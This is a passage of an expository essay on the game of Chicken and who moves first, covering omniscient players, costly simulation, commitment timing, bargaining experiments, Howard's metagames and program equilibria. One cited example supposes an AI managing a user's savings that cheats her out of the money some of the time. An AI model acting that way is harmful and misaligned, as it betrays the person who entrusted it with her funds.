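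Brams used only the order in which players rank the outcomes, not the size of the payoffs. There are 78 structurally distinct games in which two players have two options each and never rank two outcomes equally. The paradox occurs in full in only six of them, including Chicken. In two others, the human gets only their second-best outcome, but the omniscient being ranks that outcome even lower. Both players would prefer another outcome in these two games, but they can't reach it if one is omniscient and the other knows it.

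Brams proposed changing the rules to protect the omniscient player. The players' first choices only set a starting point, and they can then take turns changing their moves. Suppose both drivers start by swerving. With the payoffs used here, A could switch to going straight and get 1. But B could then go straight too, knowing that A would rather swerve for -1 than stay at -10. Once A swerved, B would have 1 and would not move again. A can foresee ending up with -1, so A prefers to leave both drivers swerving, and B reasons the same way.

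This works only if players can back out of a crash. That may be reasonable for a slow political confrontation, but not for two cars. Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, argued against Brams that the paradox has no resolution in "normal games". If that means games where each player chooses only once, the two positions are compatible, because Brams escapes the paradox by allowing further moves.

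Omniscience is also an extreme assumption. In *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games*, Brams and Kilgour (2017) studied a predictor who is right with a probability p of more than one half and always acts on the prediction. The other player knows p and chooses the strategy with the highest average payoff. Brams and Kilgour applied the model mainly to other games, but it is easy to apply to Chicken.

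Let A be the predictor. If B goes straight, A swerves with probability p and crashes into B otherwise, so B averages 11p - 10. If B swerves, A goes straight with probability p and swerves otherwise, so B averages -p. Going straight is better for B when p is above 5/6, or about 83%.

| Accuracy of A's predictions | B's better choice | B's average | A's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Swerve | -0.6 | 0.6 |
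| 80% | Swerve | -0.8 | 0.8 |
| 90% | Go straight | -0.1 | -1.9 |
| 100% | Go straight | 1 | -1 |

Better predictions raise A's average up to the threshold, but crossing it lowers that average sharply. If A's accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, A's average falls by 2.7 points, because B now goes straight and A sometimes fails to predict it. Further gains in accuracy help A again by preventing crashes, but even perfect predictions bring A's average back only to -1, which is what A would get by ignoring them and always swerving.

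The threshold rises as the crash gets worse. If the loss from a crash is C instead of 10, B should go straight only when p is above C/(C + 2). For a loss of 1,000, that is about 99.8%. The weaker reasoner therefore wins only if the stronger one simulates it very reliably, and almost perfectly when a crash would be catastrophic.

### When simulation has a price

In the examples so far, the stronger player always looked at what the other would do. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) makes looking optional. It takes an ordinary game and lets one player, here A, give up an amount c of its payoff to learn exactly what B will do, including how any randomizing will turn out. A then plays the best reply. B either doesn't learn whether A has simulated or can't react to it.

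In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and could let an AI from a company called Bobble manage the money. If the AI cooperates, Alice and Bobble split a $50,000 profit evenly, but Bobble could instead have it take the whole $150,000. Alice expects to lose her money, so she walks away. Now suppose she can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI first. In one equilibrium, Alice simulates five times in six and otherwise trusts Bobble without simulating, while Bobble cheats 7% of the time. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000.

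Bobble cheats just often enough to make simulation worth its cost. If the cost falls a little, Bobble cheats less and Alice simulates as often as before. Kovařík and colleagues proved that this pattern holds generally, except at a limited number of costs where the equilibrium can change abruptly. They also proved that if distrust of the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, a low enough simulation cost creates an equilibrium that both players prefer to any they had without simulation.

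When one player's gain is always the other's loss, as in rock-paper-scissors, simulation can't hurt the simulator or help the other player. In other games, it can hurt both players. For example, two people could start a profitable business and protect the profits with a password that one of them chooses. If the other can easily simulate that choice, the money isn't safe, so the business never starts.

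If c, the payoff A gives up to simulate B, is too high, A never simulates and the game is unchanged. If c is negative, A is better off simulating no matter what B does, so A always simulates and B becomes the leader. Dai proposed the same order, but here it follows from the players' incentives.

One of their examples bears on Yudkowsky's view that nobody should regret having more power. Without simulation, B has one move that is better whatever A does, and the only equilibrium gives A 2 and B 1. If B expects A to simulate, B can choose the other move, and A's best reply then gives A 1 and B 2. This outcome becomes a second equilibrium when simulation is free, and the only equilibrium when simulation is subsidized. A can therefore lose from having a free power that it doesn't have to use. But the model assumes that A always gives the best reply to what the simulation reveals. Yudkowsky thought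 that a rational agent could choose to respond in some other way, so the example refutes his principle only for agents who can't choose a different response.

In Chicken, subsidized simulation removes the mixed equilibrium and the one in which A wins, leaving only the one in which B always goes straight and A always swerves. Leaving aside the subsidy itself, this can only hurt A or make no difference. In the mixed equilibrium, a driver who swerves gets 0 most of the time and -1 otherwise, so the average is always above -1. With the payoffs used here, losing that equilibrium lowers A's average payoff from -0.1 to -1. Kovařík and colleagues said that simulation could be bad, neutral or even good for A, depending on which equilibrium the players would otherwise have reached. They described the mixed equilibrium as worse for both players than either of the others, which is true of some similar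 games but not of Chicken.

If simulating B reduces A's payoff by c, however, B may not win. Kovařík and colleagues proved that any equilibrium in which neither player randomizes survives whenever c is zero or more. It is therefore still an equilibrium for A to go straight without simulating while B swerves, or for A to swerve while B goes straight. The mixed equilibrium survives only if c is at least 0.9, the amount A would gain by knowing B's move.

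Below that cost, a different equilibrium replaces it. Suppose c is 0.09. A simulates B nine times in eleven and otherwise goes straight without simulating, and B goes straight 1% of the time. B averages -1 whether B swerves or goes straight, because the crashes when A doesn't simulate offset what B gains by going straight when A simulates and swerves. A averages 0.89 after subtracting the cost of simulation. A has far more information than B in this equilibrium and still nearly always wins.

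Dai's order therefore depends on more than the ability to simulate the other player, because B can be sure of winning only if it can rely on A to use that ability. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's claim that a player can always use less computing power, provided the other player expects it to.

### When each player can simulate the other

Dai's rule applies only when one player can simulate the other but not the reverse. Kovařík and colleagues made the same assumption and left simulation by both sides to future work. If both players simulate each other, A's program runs B's program, which runs A's program, and so on, so neither may ever finish. Dai pointed out that a player with more computing power can keep simulating a weaker one until the weaker one runs out of time and has to choose. This restores an order of moves only when the players have unequal computing power.

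Yudkowsky said that in the simple cases he knew how to analyze, the loop of mutual simulation ends quickly because the agent stops it. When A simulates B simulating A, A replaces the inner copy of itself with the choice it is considering and sees how B responds. But this treats A's choice as coming first. If B does the same, each driver finds that going straight will make the other swerve, so both go straight and crash.

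Suppose instead that each driver takes the other's choice as given. Each then needs an initial prediction of the other, and that prediction can make itself true. If both predict that A will go straight, B swerves and A does go straight, and the same holds with the roles reversed. Identical programs can avoid the problem by recognizing that they will choose alike. Programs that differ must decide which prediction to start from, which is the same problem as deciding who goes first.

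Both players make predictions even in the case that Dai's rule covers. A simulates B's move, but B also predicts that A will swerve on seeing B go straight. B doesn't need much computing power for this prediction, which would be wrong if A's program went straight whatever the simulation showed. In program games, where each player submits a program that can read the other's, both players can choose how their programs will respond. A's ability to simulate B therefore doesn't determine how A responds to what the simulation shows.

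## What equilibria result when both players may commit early

Now suppose neither driver can simulate the other, and both have the same opportunity to move first. Economists met a similar problem in the duopoly, a market with two sellers. Heinrich von Stackelberg argued in 1934 that a firm often earns more by fixing its output before its rival does, so each firm would like to lead. According to *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1996), he concluded that theory can't generally determine which firm will lead.

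Later economists built models of endogenous timing, in which the players' choices determine the order of moves. Hamilton and Slutsky (1990) proposed two, which give very different results in Chicken.

### Choosing only when to move

The simpler model is a timing game. Each player chooses to move early or late, and both learn these choices before anyone acts. If they choose different times, the late player sees the early player's move before replying. If they choose the same time, they move simultaneously.

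In Chicken, a driver who moves early alone therefore wins. Suppose that drivers who move simultaneously play the symmetric equilibrium and average -0.1 each.

| | B moves early | B moves late |
|---|---|---|
| A moves early | -0.1, -0.1 | 1, -1 |
| A moves late | -1, 1 | -0.1, -0.1 |

Moving early is better for A whatever B does. If B moves early, A gets -0.1 instead of -1, and if B moves late, A gets 1 instead of -0.1. The same is true for B. Both therefore move early, so neither moves first.

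This is close to Yudkowsky's claim that neither driver will be first because both want to be. The contest is milder here, though, because a driver who chooses "early" hasn't thrown out the steering wheel and can still swerve. If both try to lead, they play ordinary Chicken and have lost nothing by trying. Van Damme and Hurkens describe a similar duopoly model by Spencer and Brander, in which a firm that moves early knows when its rival will move. Two similar firms end up choosing their outputs simultaneously, early if demand is fairly predictable and late if it isn't.

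The timing game also rests on an assumption about what happens when the drivers move simultaneously. If both expected A to win in that case, A would win without moving first.

### Committing early to an action

Hamilton and Slutsky's other model is a commitment game. Each player acts in one of two periods, and moving early now means choosing an action that the player can't change. A player who waits sees what the other did early, but a player who acts early doesn't know whether the other is also acting early.

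Suppose two firms share a market in which the price is 12 minus their total output and production costs nothing. If one firm leads, its best output is 6, and the other's best reply is 3. The price is then 3, so the leader earns 18 and the follower 9. If both wait, each produces 4, the price is 4 and each earns 16. If both commit to producing 6, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything.

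| | Firm B commits | Firm B waits |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A commits | 0, 0 | 18, 9 |
| Firm A waits | 9, 18 | 16, 16 |

This is a game of Chicken, because each firm wants to commit while the other waits, and both do worst if both commit. The opportunity to commit early created this game. The firms' original choice of outputs was not a game of Chicken, since without early commitments they would have produced 4 each.

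In Chicken, letting both drivers commit early creates a second game much like the first. A driver gains nothing by committing early to swerve, because a driver who waits can still swerve later, so the choice is between committing to go straight and waiting. If both drivers swerve when neither has committed, the payoffs are the same as in the original game, and there are again three equilibria. In one, A commits and B waits. In another, B commits and A waits. In the third, each commits with some probability.

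In *Commitment robust equilibria and endogenous timing*, van Damme and Hurkens (1993) asked whether two players who would each profit from leading might both be afraid to try. In Chicken, the danger of a crash can't make both drivers certain to wait in equilibrium, because a driver who is sure that the other will wait can commit and get 1.

They also proved that a mixed equilibrium of the original game survives in the commitment game only if neither player would gain from being the only one to move first. Chicken's mixed equilibrium fails this condition. If one driver commits early to a random choice, going straight 10% of the time, the other can wait, see the result and reply optimally, averaging 0.8 instead of -0.1. If both drivers plan to randomize late, either can get 1 by committing early to go straight. A different mixed equilibrium, worse for both drivers, takes its place.

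### Adding earlier chances to commit

Suppose there are several rounds, and in each one both drivers simultaneously decide whether to commit to going straight. If only one commits, the other sees this and swerves. If neither commits, they go on to the next round, and if no rounds are left, both swerve.

Let v be the average payoff that each driver expects if neither commits in the current round, and let q be the probability that each commits now. A driver who commits gets -10 with probability q and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 - 11q. A driver who waits gets -1 with probability q and v otherwise, an average of -q + (1 - q)v. The drivers are willing to randomize only if these averages are equal, which gives

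q = (1 - v)/(10 - v).

Putting this value of q into 1 - 11q gives the average payoff from entering the round:

(10v - 1)/(10 - v).

If neither driver has committed by the end of the last round, both swerve, so v = 0. With one round, q is 1/10 and each driver averages -0.1, as in ordinary Chicken. When an earlier round is added, v for that round is -0.1, the average from the one-round game. Each driver then commits in the first round with probability 1.1/10.1, or 10.9%, and averages -2/10.1, or -0.198, over the whole game. This two-round game is Hamilton and Slutsky's commitment game applied to Chicken. Repeating the calculation gives the rest of the table.

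| Number of rounds | Chance that each driver commits in the first round | Average payoff | Chance of a crash | Chance that neither ever commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | -0.10 | 1.00% | 81% |
| 2 | 10.9% | -0.198 | 1.98% | 64% |
| 3 | 11.7% | -0.292 | 2.92% | 50% |
| 10 | 16.0% | -0.763 | 7.63% | 6% |
| Limit | 18.2% | -1 | 10% | 0% |

Each extra opportunity to commit hurts both drivers, although neither has to use it. In this equilibrium a driver is always willing to wait, so each driver's average payoff equals the average payoff from waiting in every round. Waiting in every round yields -1 if the other driver ever commits and 0 if not. More rounds make it more likely that the other driver will commit at some point. In the limit this is certain, and each driver averages -1, the same as giving way at the start.

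In the limit, each driver still wins 45% of the time but also loses 45% of the time, so the wins and losses cancel. The remaining 10% chance of a crash lowers each driver's average score by 1 point. The chance of winning gives the drivers no net benefit because they take on just enough risk of crashing to offset it.

The drivers are also most likely to commit in the first round. In the three-round game, each commits with probability 11.7% in the first round, 10.9% in the second and 10% in the third. Waiting is less attractive in the first round because a driver who waits still faces two more rounds of the same contest.

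A worse crash makes drivers more cautious, which helps them in ordinary Chicken, but this protection disappears with enough rounds. If a crash gives each driver -C, a round is worth (Cv - 1)/(C - v), and the average payoff still approaches -1 for any C above 1. When a crash gives -1,000, the chance of one approaches only 0.1%, but this is enough to cancel the benefit of winning. The average falls far more slowly, however, reaching -0.76 after about 1,000 rounds, compared with 10 rounds when a crash gives -10.

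Drivers on a road have few chances to commit before the other can respond. Players who can commit at any stage of their reasoning may have very many, and it may be unclear which comes first. But the calculation assumes that the drivers randomize independently and that each treats the other's strategy as fixed. Two TDT copies that recognized each other would never commit and would get 0 however many rounds there were.

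### What it means to have no stable order

Each order of moves in Chicken is an equilibrium of the commitment game, so it is stable once the drivers expect it. Saying that Chicken has no stable order can therefore be misleading.

The players' positions are identical, so they have no reason to expect one order of moves over the other. The only equilibrium in which both use the same strategy is the mixed one, where either one player becomes the leader by chance or neither does.

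Robert Rosenthal proposed a stricter test of stability in 1991. An equilibrium is "commitment-robust" if no player could do better by moving first and letting the other see the move. None of Chicken's three equilibria passes. When A wins, B would get 1 instead of -1 by moving first, and in the mixed equilibrium either driver would gain. But the two lopsided equilibria can still hold, because a driver can't move first if the other has already committed. Van Damme and Hurkens criticized the test on similar grounds in 1993, because it compares the original game with games that assign one player the first move.

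A difference between the players can be a reason to expect one order of moves. In their later paper, van Damme and Hurkens used risk dominance, a method for finding the less risky of two equilibria. When each player has two choices, the method takes the amount each player would lose by departing from an equilibrium alone and multiplies the two losses. The equilibrium with the larger product is less risky.

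In the commitment game with a single round, if A is supposed to lead, A loses 1 by waiting and B loses 9 by committing too, so the product of these losses is 9. The product is the same if B is supposed to lead, so the method doesn't determine who leads when the drivers are identical. If a crash instead gives B -20 and A still gets -10, the product rises to 19 for the order in which A leads and stays at 9 for the other. Under the method, A then leads because A has less to lose from a crash.

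In the duopoly, the firm with lower costs leads. Suppose firm B now pays 1 for each unit it produces and firm A still pays nothing. If both commit to their best outputs as leader, A earns 3.25 and B loses 2.5. A also gains more than B from leading. In the full game a firm can commit to any output, so Van Damme and Hurkens needed a much longer calculation, but they reached the same result.

This is a reason to expect the lower-cost firm to lead, but it doesn't force the other firm to follow. If B commits and A believes it has, A still does best to give way. Risk considerations determine the order of moves only if both firms reason from them and expect each other to do so. Dowrick (1986) studied the simplified game in which each firm either commits or waits, and thought it had "no obvious solution".

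Other differences can also matter. Van Damme and Hurkens mention models in which a large firm leads many small ones, a firm that doesn't mind risk leads one that does, or a firm that knows more about demand leads one that knows less. The last result is compatible with Dai's rule that the driver who knows more goes second, because the rule concerns a different kind of knowledge. Dai's stronger player knows what the other player will do and can respond to it, whereas a firm can know more about demand without knowing what its rival will choose.

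*A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Behavior in the Action Commitment Game* (Carvalho and Santos-Pinto, 2013) assumes that players reason to different depths and that each responds to others who reason less deeply. In Chicken, a driver who thinks the other is equally likely to commit or wait averages -4.5 by committing and -0.5 by waiting, so this driver waits. A driver who reasons one step further expects the other to wait, and so commits. If only one driver takes this extra step, that driver moves first, but if both take it, they crash.

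Carvalho and Santos-Pinto found that realistic depths of reasoning rule out the equilibria with a full leader and follower in their duopoly. The firms may instead choose simultaneously, sometimes after both have delayed, or one may commit to a smaller output than the usual leader's. Clear leaders and followers have also been rare in laboratory versions of the game. Real players may therefore not reach an outcome with a clear leader, even though equilibrium theory allows either firm to lead.

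### Letting a shared signal choose

A random signal can give identical drivers a reason to expect one order of moves. Suppose both watch a coin toss. A goes straight and B swerves on heads, and they switch roles on tails. On heads, A gets 1 and would get 0 by swerving, while B gets -1 and would get -10 by going straight. Neither gains by ignoring the coin, and the same is true on tails. Each driver averages 0, and they never crash.

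This is a correlated equilibrium, an idea the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced in the 1970s. The players' choices depend on a signal, and no player gains by departing from the action it assigns. The drivers' decisions are correlated because both drivers respond to the coin, even if they reason in completely different ways.

The signal need not reveal everything to both drivers. A referee could privately tell each driver what to do, sometimes telling both to swerve. A driver told to swerve will obey only if there is at least a 10% chance that the other is going straight. The referee can therefore tell both to swerve in up to 9/11 of races, or about 82%, and pick a winner at random in the rest. Each driver's average payoff is still 0, but most races have no loser.

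To use the coin, both drivers must see the same toss, and each must expect the other to act on it. They must also already share a way of telling the cars apart and a rule for which one goes straight on heads. If A thinks heads means that A goes straight, and B thinks it means that B does, they crash on heads and both swerve on tails, for an average payoff of -5 each.

The drivers still have to coordinate on one rule, but agreeing should be easier than it was for the owners of the red and blue cars, because neither driver cares who gets heads before a fair toss.

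Small errors can make the drivers worse off with the signal than without it. Suppose the drivers see different results with probability e, and that half of these errors lead both to go straight and half lead both to swerve. The average payoff is then -5e, so at an error rate of 2% they do no better than in the mixed equilibrium without a coin. Yet following the coin remains an equilibrium until the error rate reaches 10%. Between 2% and 10%, neither driver gains by abandoning the coin alone, although both would do better in the mixed equilibrium.

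The toss must also happen before either driver can commit. It is worth 0 to each driver, the same as both swerving, so the earlier calculation applies if the drivers can commit in rounds before it. In the symmetric equilibrium with 10 such rounds, the drivers have only a 6% chance of reaching the toss.

### Bargainers who commit at the same time

Economists have also studied simultaneous commitment in bargaining, following Schelling's example of two parties who each sign a binding offer before receiving the other's. The models differ mainly in whether a commitment can fail and how much a party loses by abandoning it.

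In Crawford's 1982 model, each bargainer can commit to a position before learning how costly it will be to back down. If the two positions are incompatible and both turn out to be too costly to abandon, the bargainers reach no deal. As Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) explain in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, the outcome depends heavily on the assumptions about backing down. If both sides know the costs and can choose whether to back down, commitment typically changes how they divide the gains but doesn't prevent a deal.

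Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008) let both bargainers attempt binding commitments, at a small cost, before they negotiate. If attempts always succeed, eliminating clearly inferior strategies leaves three outcomes: one side takes all the gains, the other side does, or there is a high probability of conflict. These resemble the three equilibria of Chicken. But if each attempt succeeds only with probability s, a single outcome remains, in which both sides attempt incompatible commitments and conflict occurs with probability s², or 81% when s is 90%. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* describes such mutual attempts as potentially unavoidable when the parties can commit only before negotiations and success is uncertain.

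Less reliable commitments rule out the peaceful outcomes because, in this kind of bargaining, a player who gives in to a demand for everything gets about as little as a player who refuses. Attempting a commitment therefore risks only a small loss, and it can win everything if the other side's attempt fails.

A crash in Chicken is much worse than giving way. Suppose each driver's attempt to throw out the wheel succeeds with probability s, and a driver whose attempt fails can still swerve. If both try, each averages -10s². If only one tries, the other averages -s. Trying is therefore the better reply to an attempt only when s is below 10%, and in that range both try. Above 10%, each driver wants to try only if the other doesn't, which again leaves open who leads. If a crash gives -C, the threshold is 1/C. In the bargaining model, conflict is about as bad as giving in, which corresponds to C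 = 1, so both sides try whenever s is below 100%.

Renou (2009) studied a more general kind of unconditional commitment. Each player first rules out some of their own actions, and once everyone has seen which actions remain, they play the reduced game. According to *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), this can improve the outcome when giving up a threat encourages others to cooperate. It doesn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player who gives up defection only makes it safe for the other to defect.

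Chlaß and Miettinen note that commitments also preserve the original game's equilibria if they are free, permanent and certain to succeed. In Chicken, these are the two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight. If A has ruled out swerving and B has ruled out going straight, neither would have gained by committing differently. Since each driver has only two actions, ruling one out is the same as committing to the other, so Renou's more flexible commitments can't help the drivers decide who leads.

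Unlike drivers in Chicken, bargainers may get another chance after a clash. In *Tough negotiations*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) assumed that commitments wear off at random times and that a negotiator without a commitment can make a new one. Because a clash only delays agreement, both sides begin by committing to incompatible offers. They agree when one commitment wears off, and the terms are more equal when commitments wear off faster.

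Chlaß and Miettinen tested simultaneous commitment in the laboratory. A proposer and a responder bargained over 12 euros. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, only the responder could commit to a minimum share beforehand. In another, both could commit at the same time.

Standard theory predicts that a responder who alone can commit will demand 10 euros, since the proposer can't get more than 2 euros by refusing. When both can commit, many pairs of compatible demands are equilibria. But the proposer gains nothing by committing, because a proposer who waits can see the responder's demand and take whatever is left. If proposers reason this way, responders should again demand 10 euros.

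The participants behaved differently. Responders demanded about half of the money, and clustered even more closely around half when both sides could commit. Proposers also committed to about half, although in theory they had no reason to commit. By the later rounds, almost every pair reached a deal in both versions, while many pairs still failed to agree in an ultimatum game without commitments. Chlaß and Miettinen think that reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain the results.

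The participants could therefore both commit at once without much conflict, but they had an obvious compromise, which was to split evenly. Two demands for half are compatible, and neither participant gains by asking for more if the other won't move. In Chicken, the even outcome is for both drivers to swerve, but either can gain by going straight if the other swerves. The drivers could toss a coin to give each an equal chance of winning, but the participants could split evenly without one.

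### Commitments that need both players' consent

Zhu and colleagues trained AI agents with a different kind of commitment. Each agent proposes an action for itself, sees all the proposals, and then decides whether to accept the joint plan. The plan binds the agents only if everyone accepts, which makes it a simple conditional commitment. Otherwise, they choose independently.

The experiments didn't include Chicken, but one game had some of the same conflict. If only one agent yields, it gets -1 and the other gets 2. Otherwise, both get 0. An agent acting alone always does better by refusing to yield, and no plan for a single round benefits both. When the agents could commit to plans covering several rounds, they learned to take turns yielding, and each gained an average of 0.5 points per round.

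Taking turns is less valuable with the Chicken payoffs used here, because a win and a loss add up to 0. On average, it would improve on the mixed equilibrium's -0.1 but do no better than both swerving. The agents also needed plans that covered several rounds, whereas in a single race the driver who yields has no later chance to win.

Requiring consent removes the rush to commit. Suppose two drivers can use this system once and will play the mixed equilibrium if they don't agree. If A proposes to go straight and B proposes to swerve, B rejects the plan, because accepting gives B -1 and refusing gives an average of -0.1. If both propose to swerve, both accept, since 0 is better than -0.1. This is an equilibrium, because if either driver proposed going straight instead, the other would refuse.

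But the agreement depends on what the drivers expect to happen if they don't reach one. If both expect A to win when negotiations fail, A has no reason to accept a plan in which both swerve. The system must also be their only way to commit. Otherwise, a driver who expects the other to wait for the negotiation can throw out the steering wheel before the proposals and get 1 instead of the 0 from the agreement.

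## Moving first with a rule instead of an action

In the models so far, a driver who committed early usually committed to going straight. A driver could instead commit to a rule, such as "swerve if the other driver swerves, and go straight otherwise". This rule threatens the other driver with a crash for going straight, but it lets both drivers swerve. But if the other driver also adopts a rule, each driver's action depends on the other's.

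Yudkowsky had described this difficulty by July 2009, a few weeks before the exchange about Chicken, in *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*. Suppose A and B play a Prisoner's Dilemma and can predict each other. If B will cooperate regardless, A does better by defecting. So A should cooperate only if B will cooperate if it predicts that A will and defect otherwise. The same is true for B. A's choice therefore depends on how B's choice depends on A's, which depends on how A's choice depends on B's, and so on without end.

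TDT could already handle some cases, such as Parfit's Hitchhiker. In this problem, a selfish driver who is expert at reading faces finds a traveler dying in the desert and offers a ride to town for $100, payable on arrival. The driver's decision depends only on whether the traveler will pay. A TDT agent therefore compares paying $100 with dying in the desert, and pays. TDT also handled symmetric problems between players who reasoned alike, such as the twin Prisoner's Dilemma. But Yudkowsky had no general way to end the regress.

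In Chicken, the regress can leave several answers or none. Suppose each driver's rule is to do the opposite of what the other does. Both rules are satisfied if A goes straight and B swerves, or the reverse. If each driver copies the other, they might both swerve or both crash. If A copies B while B does the opposite of A, no pair of actions satisfies both rules. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives a similar example from retail. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50, no pair of prices is consistent with both advertisements.

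The game theorist Nigel Howard avoided these loops in 1971 by arranging rules in levels. A player chooses an action at the lowest level, and at each higher level chooses a rule for responding to the opponent's choice one level down. Howard called the resulting games metagames, and a small one is enough to show how rules can affect play in Chicken.

### Four rules for one driver

Suppose A chooses an action, and B chooses one of the four possible rules for responding to it. Neither knows the other's choice when making their own. Each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second.

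| | B always goes straight | B always swerves | B copies A | B does the opposite of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A swerves | -1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | -1, 1 |
| A goes straight | -10, -10 | 1, -1 | -10, -10 | 1, -1 |

This game has three equilibria in which neither player randomizes. In one, B always goes straight and A swerves. In the other two, A goes straight and B either always swerves or does the opposite of A. Both drivers swerving is not an equilibrium, even if B's rule is to copy A, because B could get 1 instead of 0 by always going straight.

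If B has fixed the rule "always go straight" and A knows this, A swerves and B wins. If A instead expects B to do the opposite of whatever A does, A goes straight and wins. Doing the opposite loses here even though it gives B the best available payoff against each of A's actions, which is 1 if A swerves and -1 if A goes straight. Always going straight also gives B 1 if A swerves, but it gives B a much worse payoff than -1 if A goes straight.

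B acts after A in both cases. But when B's rule is to go straight whatever A does, B is logically first, because A's action depends on B's rule and B's action doesn't depend on A's. The rule works like throwing out the steering wheel, since B wins by giving up the ability to respond.

### Rules about other rules

A can now do the same by choosing a rule that responds to B's rule. B has four rules, and A has two actions against each, so A has 2⁴ = 16 rules. One of them is to swerve if B's rule is to copy A and to go straight otherwise.

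| B's rule | A's action | B's action | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always go straight | Straight | Straight | -10 | -10 |
| Always swerve | Straight | Swerve | 1 | -1 |
| Copy A | Swerve | Swerve | 0 | 0 |
| Do the opposite of A | Straight | Swerve | 1 | -1 |

B's best choice is to copy A and get 0. A can't do better against this rule either, because if A went straight, B would too, and they would crash. Both drivers swerving is therefore an equilibrium, which it was not in the smaller game.

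It is one of 12 equilibria among the 64 ways to combine A's 16 rules with B's four. B wins in eight, A wins in two, and both drivers swerve in two. The extra level has therefore added a peaceful outcome without removing the lopsided ones, though these counts don't measure how likely each result is.

Further levels add more rules but no new outcomes. If B could choose one of the four rules in response to each of A's 16, B would have 4¹⁶ rules, or about 4.3 billion. A guaranteed crash still couldn't be an equilibrium, because either driver could avoid it by always swerving.

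The peaceful equilibrium also depends on a threat that A would not want to carry out. If B always goes straight, A's rule causes a crash, although A would rather swerve and get -1. If A instead adopts the rule that gives the best reply to each of B's rules, A swerves when B always goes straight, so B chooses to always go straight and wins. If we add another level, where B gives the best reply to each of A's 16 rules, A wins by going straight whatever B's rule is. The winner changes with each new level, as long as the player with the most elaborate rule uses it only to give best replies. Since players can always imagine another level, adding levels never determines who is first.

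The Prisoner's Dilemma is easier in this respect. Suppose B chooses among the corresponding four rules, with the payoffs from Dai's game, and A always gives the best reply. A cooperates with a player who copies A, because this gives A 5 instead of 1, and defects against B's other rules. B then gets 5 by copying and at most 1 otherwise, so both cooperate. A's threat is believable because defecting is the best reply to someone who always defects, whereas in Chicken A has to be willing to crash.

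Kalai and colleagues write that Howard's model had few applications, perhaps because of its complexity. Later work replaced the model's levels with programs or contracts that can respond to each other directly.

### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies program games, in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

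In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Tennenholtz's program compares its own text with the other program's. It cooperates if they are the same and defects otherwise, so two copies cooperate with each other. A player who submits anything else faces a program that defects, and with Dai's payoffs gets at most 1 instead of 5.

This works because a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read, a point Tennenholtz traces to the mathematician John von Neumann. A program can compare the two files without predicting what the other program will do, so the regress never starts. Tennenholtz also excluded programs with loops, so every program finishes. Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, allowed more general programs and reduced the players' payoffs according to how long their programs took.

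The same idea works in Chicken if each program swerves when the texts match and otherwise goes straight. If both drivers submit this program, both swerve and get 0. If one driver submits a different program to try to win, the other driver's program goes straight, so the driver who deviated gets at most -1.

Unlike two TDT copies, these drivers can choose independently. Both swerving is stable because each program punishes any change to the other.

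But programs don't remove the old equilibria. A theorem in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) implies that mutual defection remains a program equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, although it is no longer the only one. Similarly, in Chicken, it is still an equilibrium if A submits "go straight" and B submits "swerve". B can read A's code, but because the code shows that A will go straight, B's best response is still to swerve.

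### How many outcomes are stable

Tennenholtz proved what economists call a folk theorem. An outcome is a program equilibrium for some set of programs if and only if players can reach it by choosing actions or randomizing independently, and it gives each player at least a certain minimum payoff. That minimum is the lowest payoff the others can hold a player to when that player gives the best reply to whatever they do.

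In Chicken, A can always get at least -1 by swerving, and B can hold A to -1 by always going straight. B's minimum is the same. The drivers can therefore support any plan that gives each of them an average of at least -1, using programs that follow the plan if their texts match and otherwise go straight. If the plan gives the drivers different parts, the program can check which driver it is acting for.

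| Plan when the programs match | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|
| A goes straight and B swerves | 1 | -1 |
| Both swerve | 0 | 0 |
| A swerves and B goes straight | -1 | 1 |
| Each goes straight 10% of the time | -0.1 | -0.1 |
| Each goes straight about 31.6% of the time | -1 | -1 |

The last plan causes a crash in a tenth of races. Neither driver gains from it, but neither can do better by changing programs alone, because the other program would respond by going straight every time. More generally, any pair of average payoffs is stable if neither is below -1 and they add up to no more than 0. These include every pair the drivers could reasonably hope for and many that are worse for both than if both swerved.

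The theorem requires that each program be able to read the other, that the players be unable to change their programs once they see each other's, and that the programs carry out their threats. Even then, both players must expect the same equilibrium. Suppose A submits the program that lets A win if B submits an identical copy, and B submits the corresponding program for B. The programs' texts differ, so both go straight and each driver gets -10.

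The problem of who moves first has therefore become one of choosing an equilibrium. The drivers still prefer different equilibria, and they still crash if they disagree.

### Recognizing a program that means the same thing

When programs compare each other's text, an extra space in one driver's code can make both go straight and crash, even if both drivers want to swerve. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle". They study programs that run the other player's program to see what it does, so the exact wording of its code matters less.

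In 2019, Oesterheld proposed a way to keep two such programs from simulating each other forever. With a small probability, the program cooperates without simulating its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent and copies what the simulation does. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until one cooperates without simulating its opponent. The programs further up the chain then copy this cooperation, one after another.

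In Chicken, the corresponding program swerves without simulating the other driver, say, 1% of the time, and otherwise runs the simulation and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, both swerve. A driver who always goes straight against this program averages -9.89, so drivers have little reason to try it. Two such programs are not quite in equilibrium, because a driver who goes straight in about one race in 2,000 gains a few millionths of a point. Copying punishes such rare aggression slightly too weakly to deter it.

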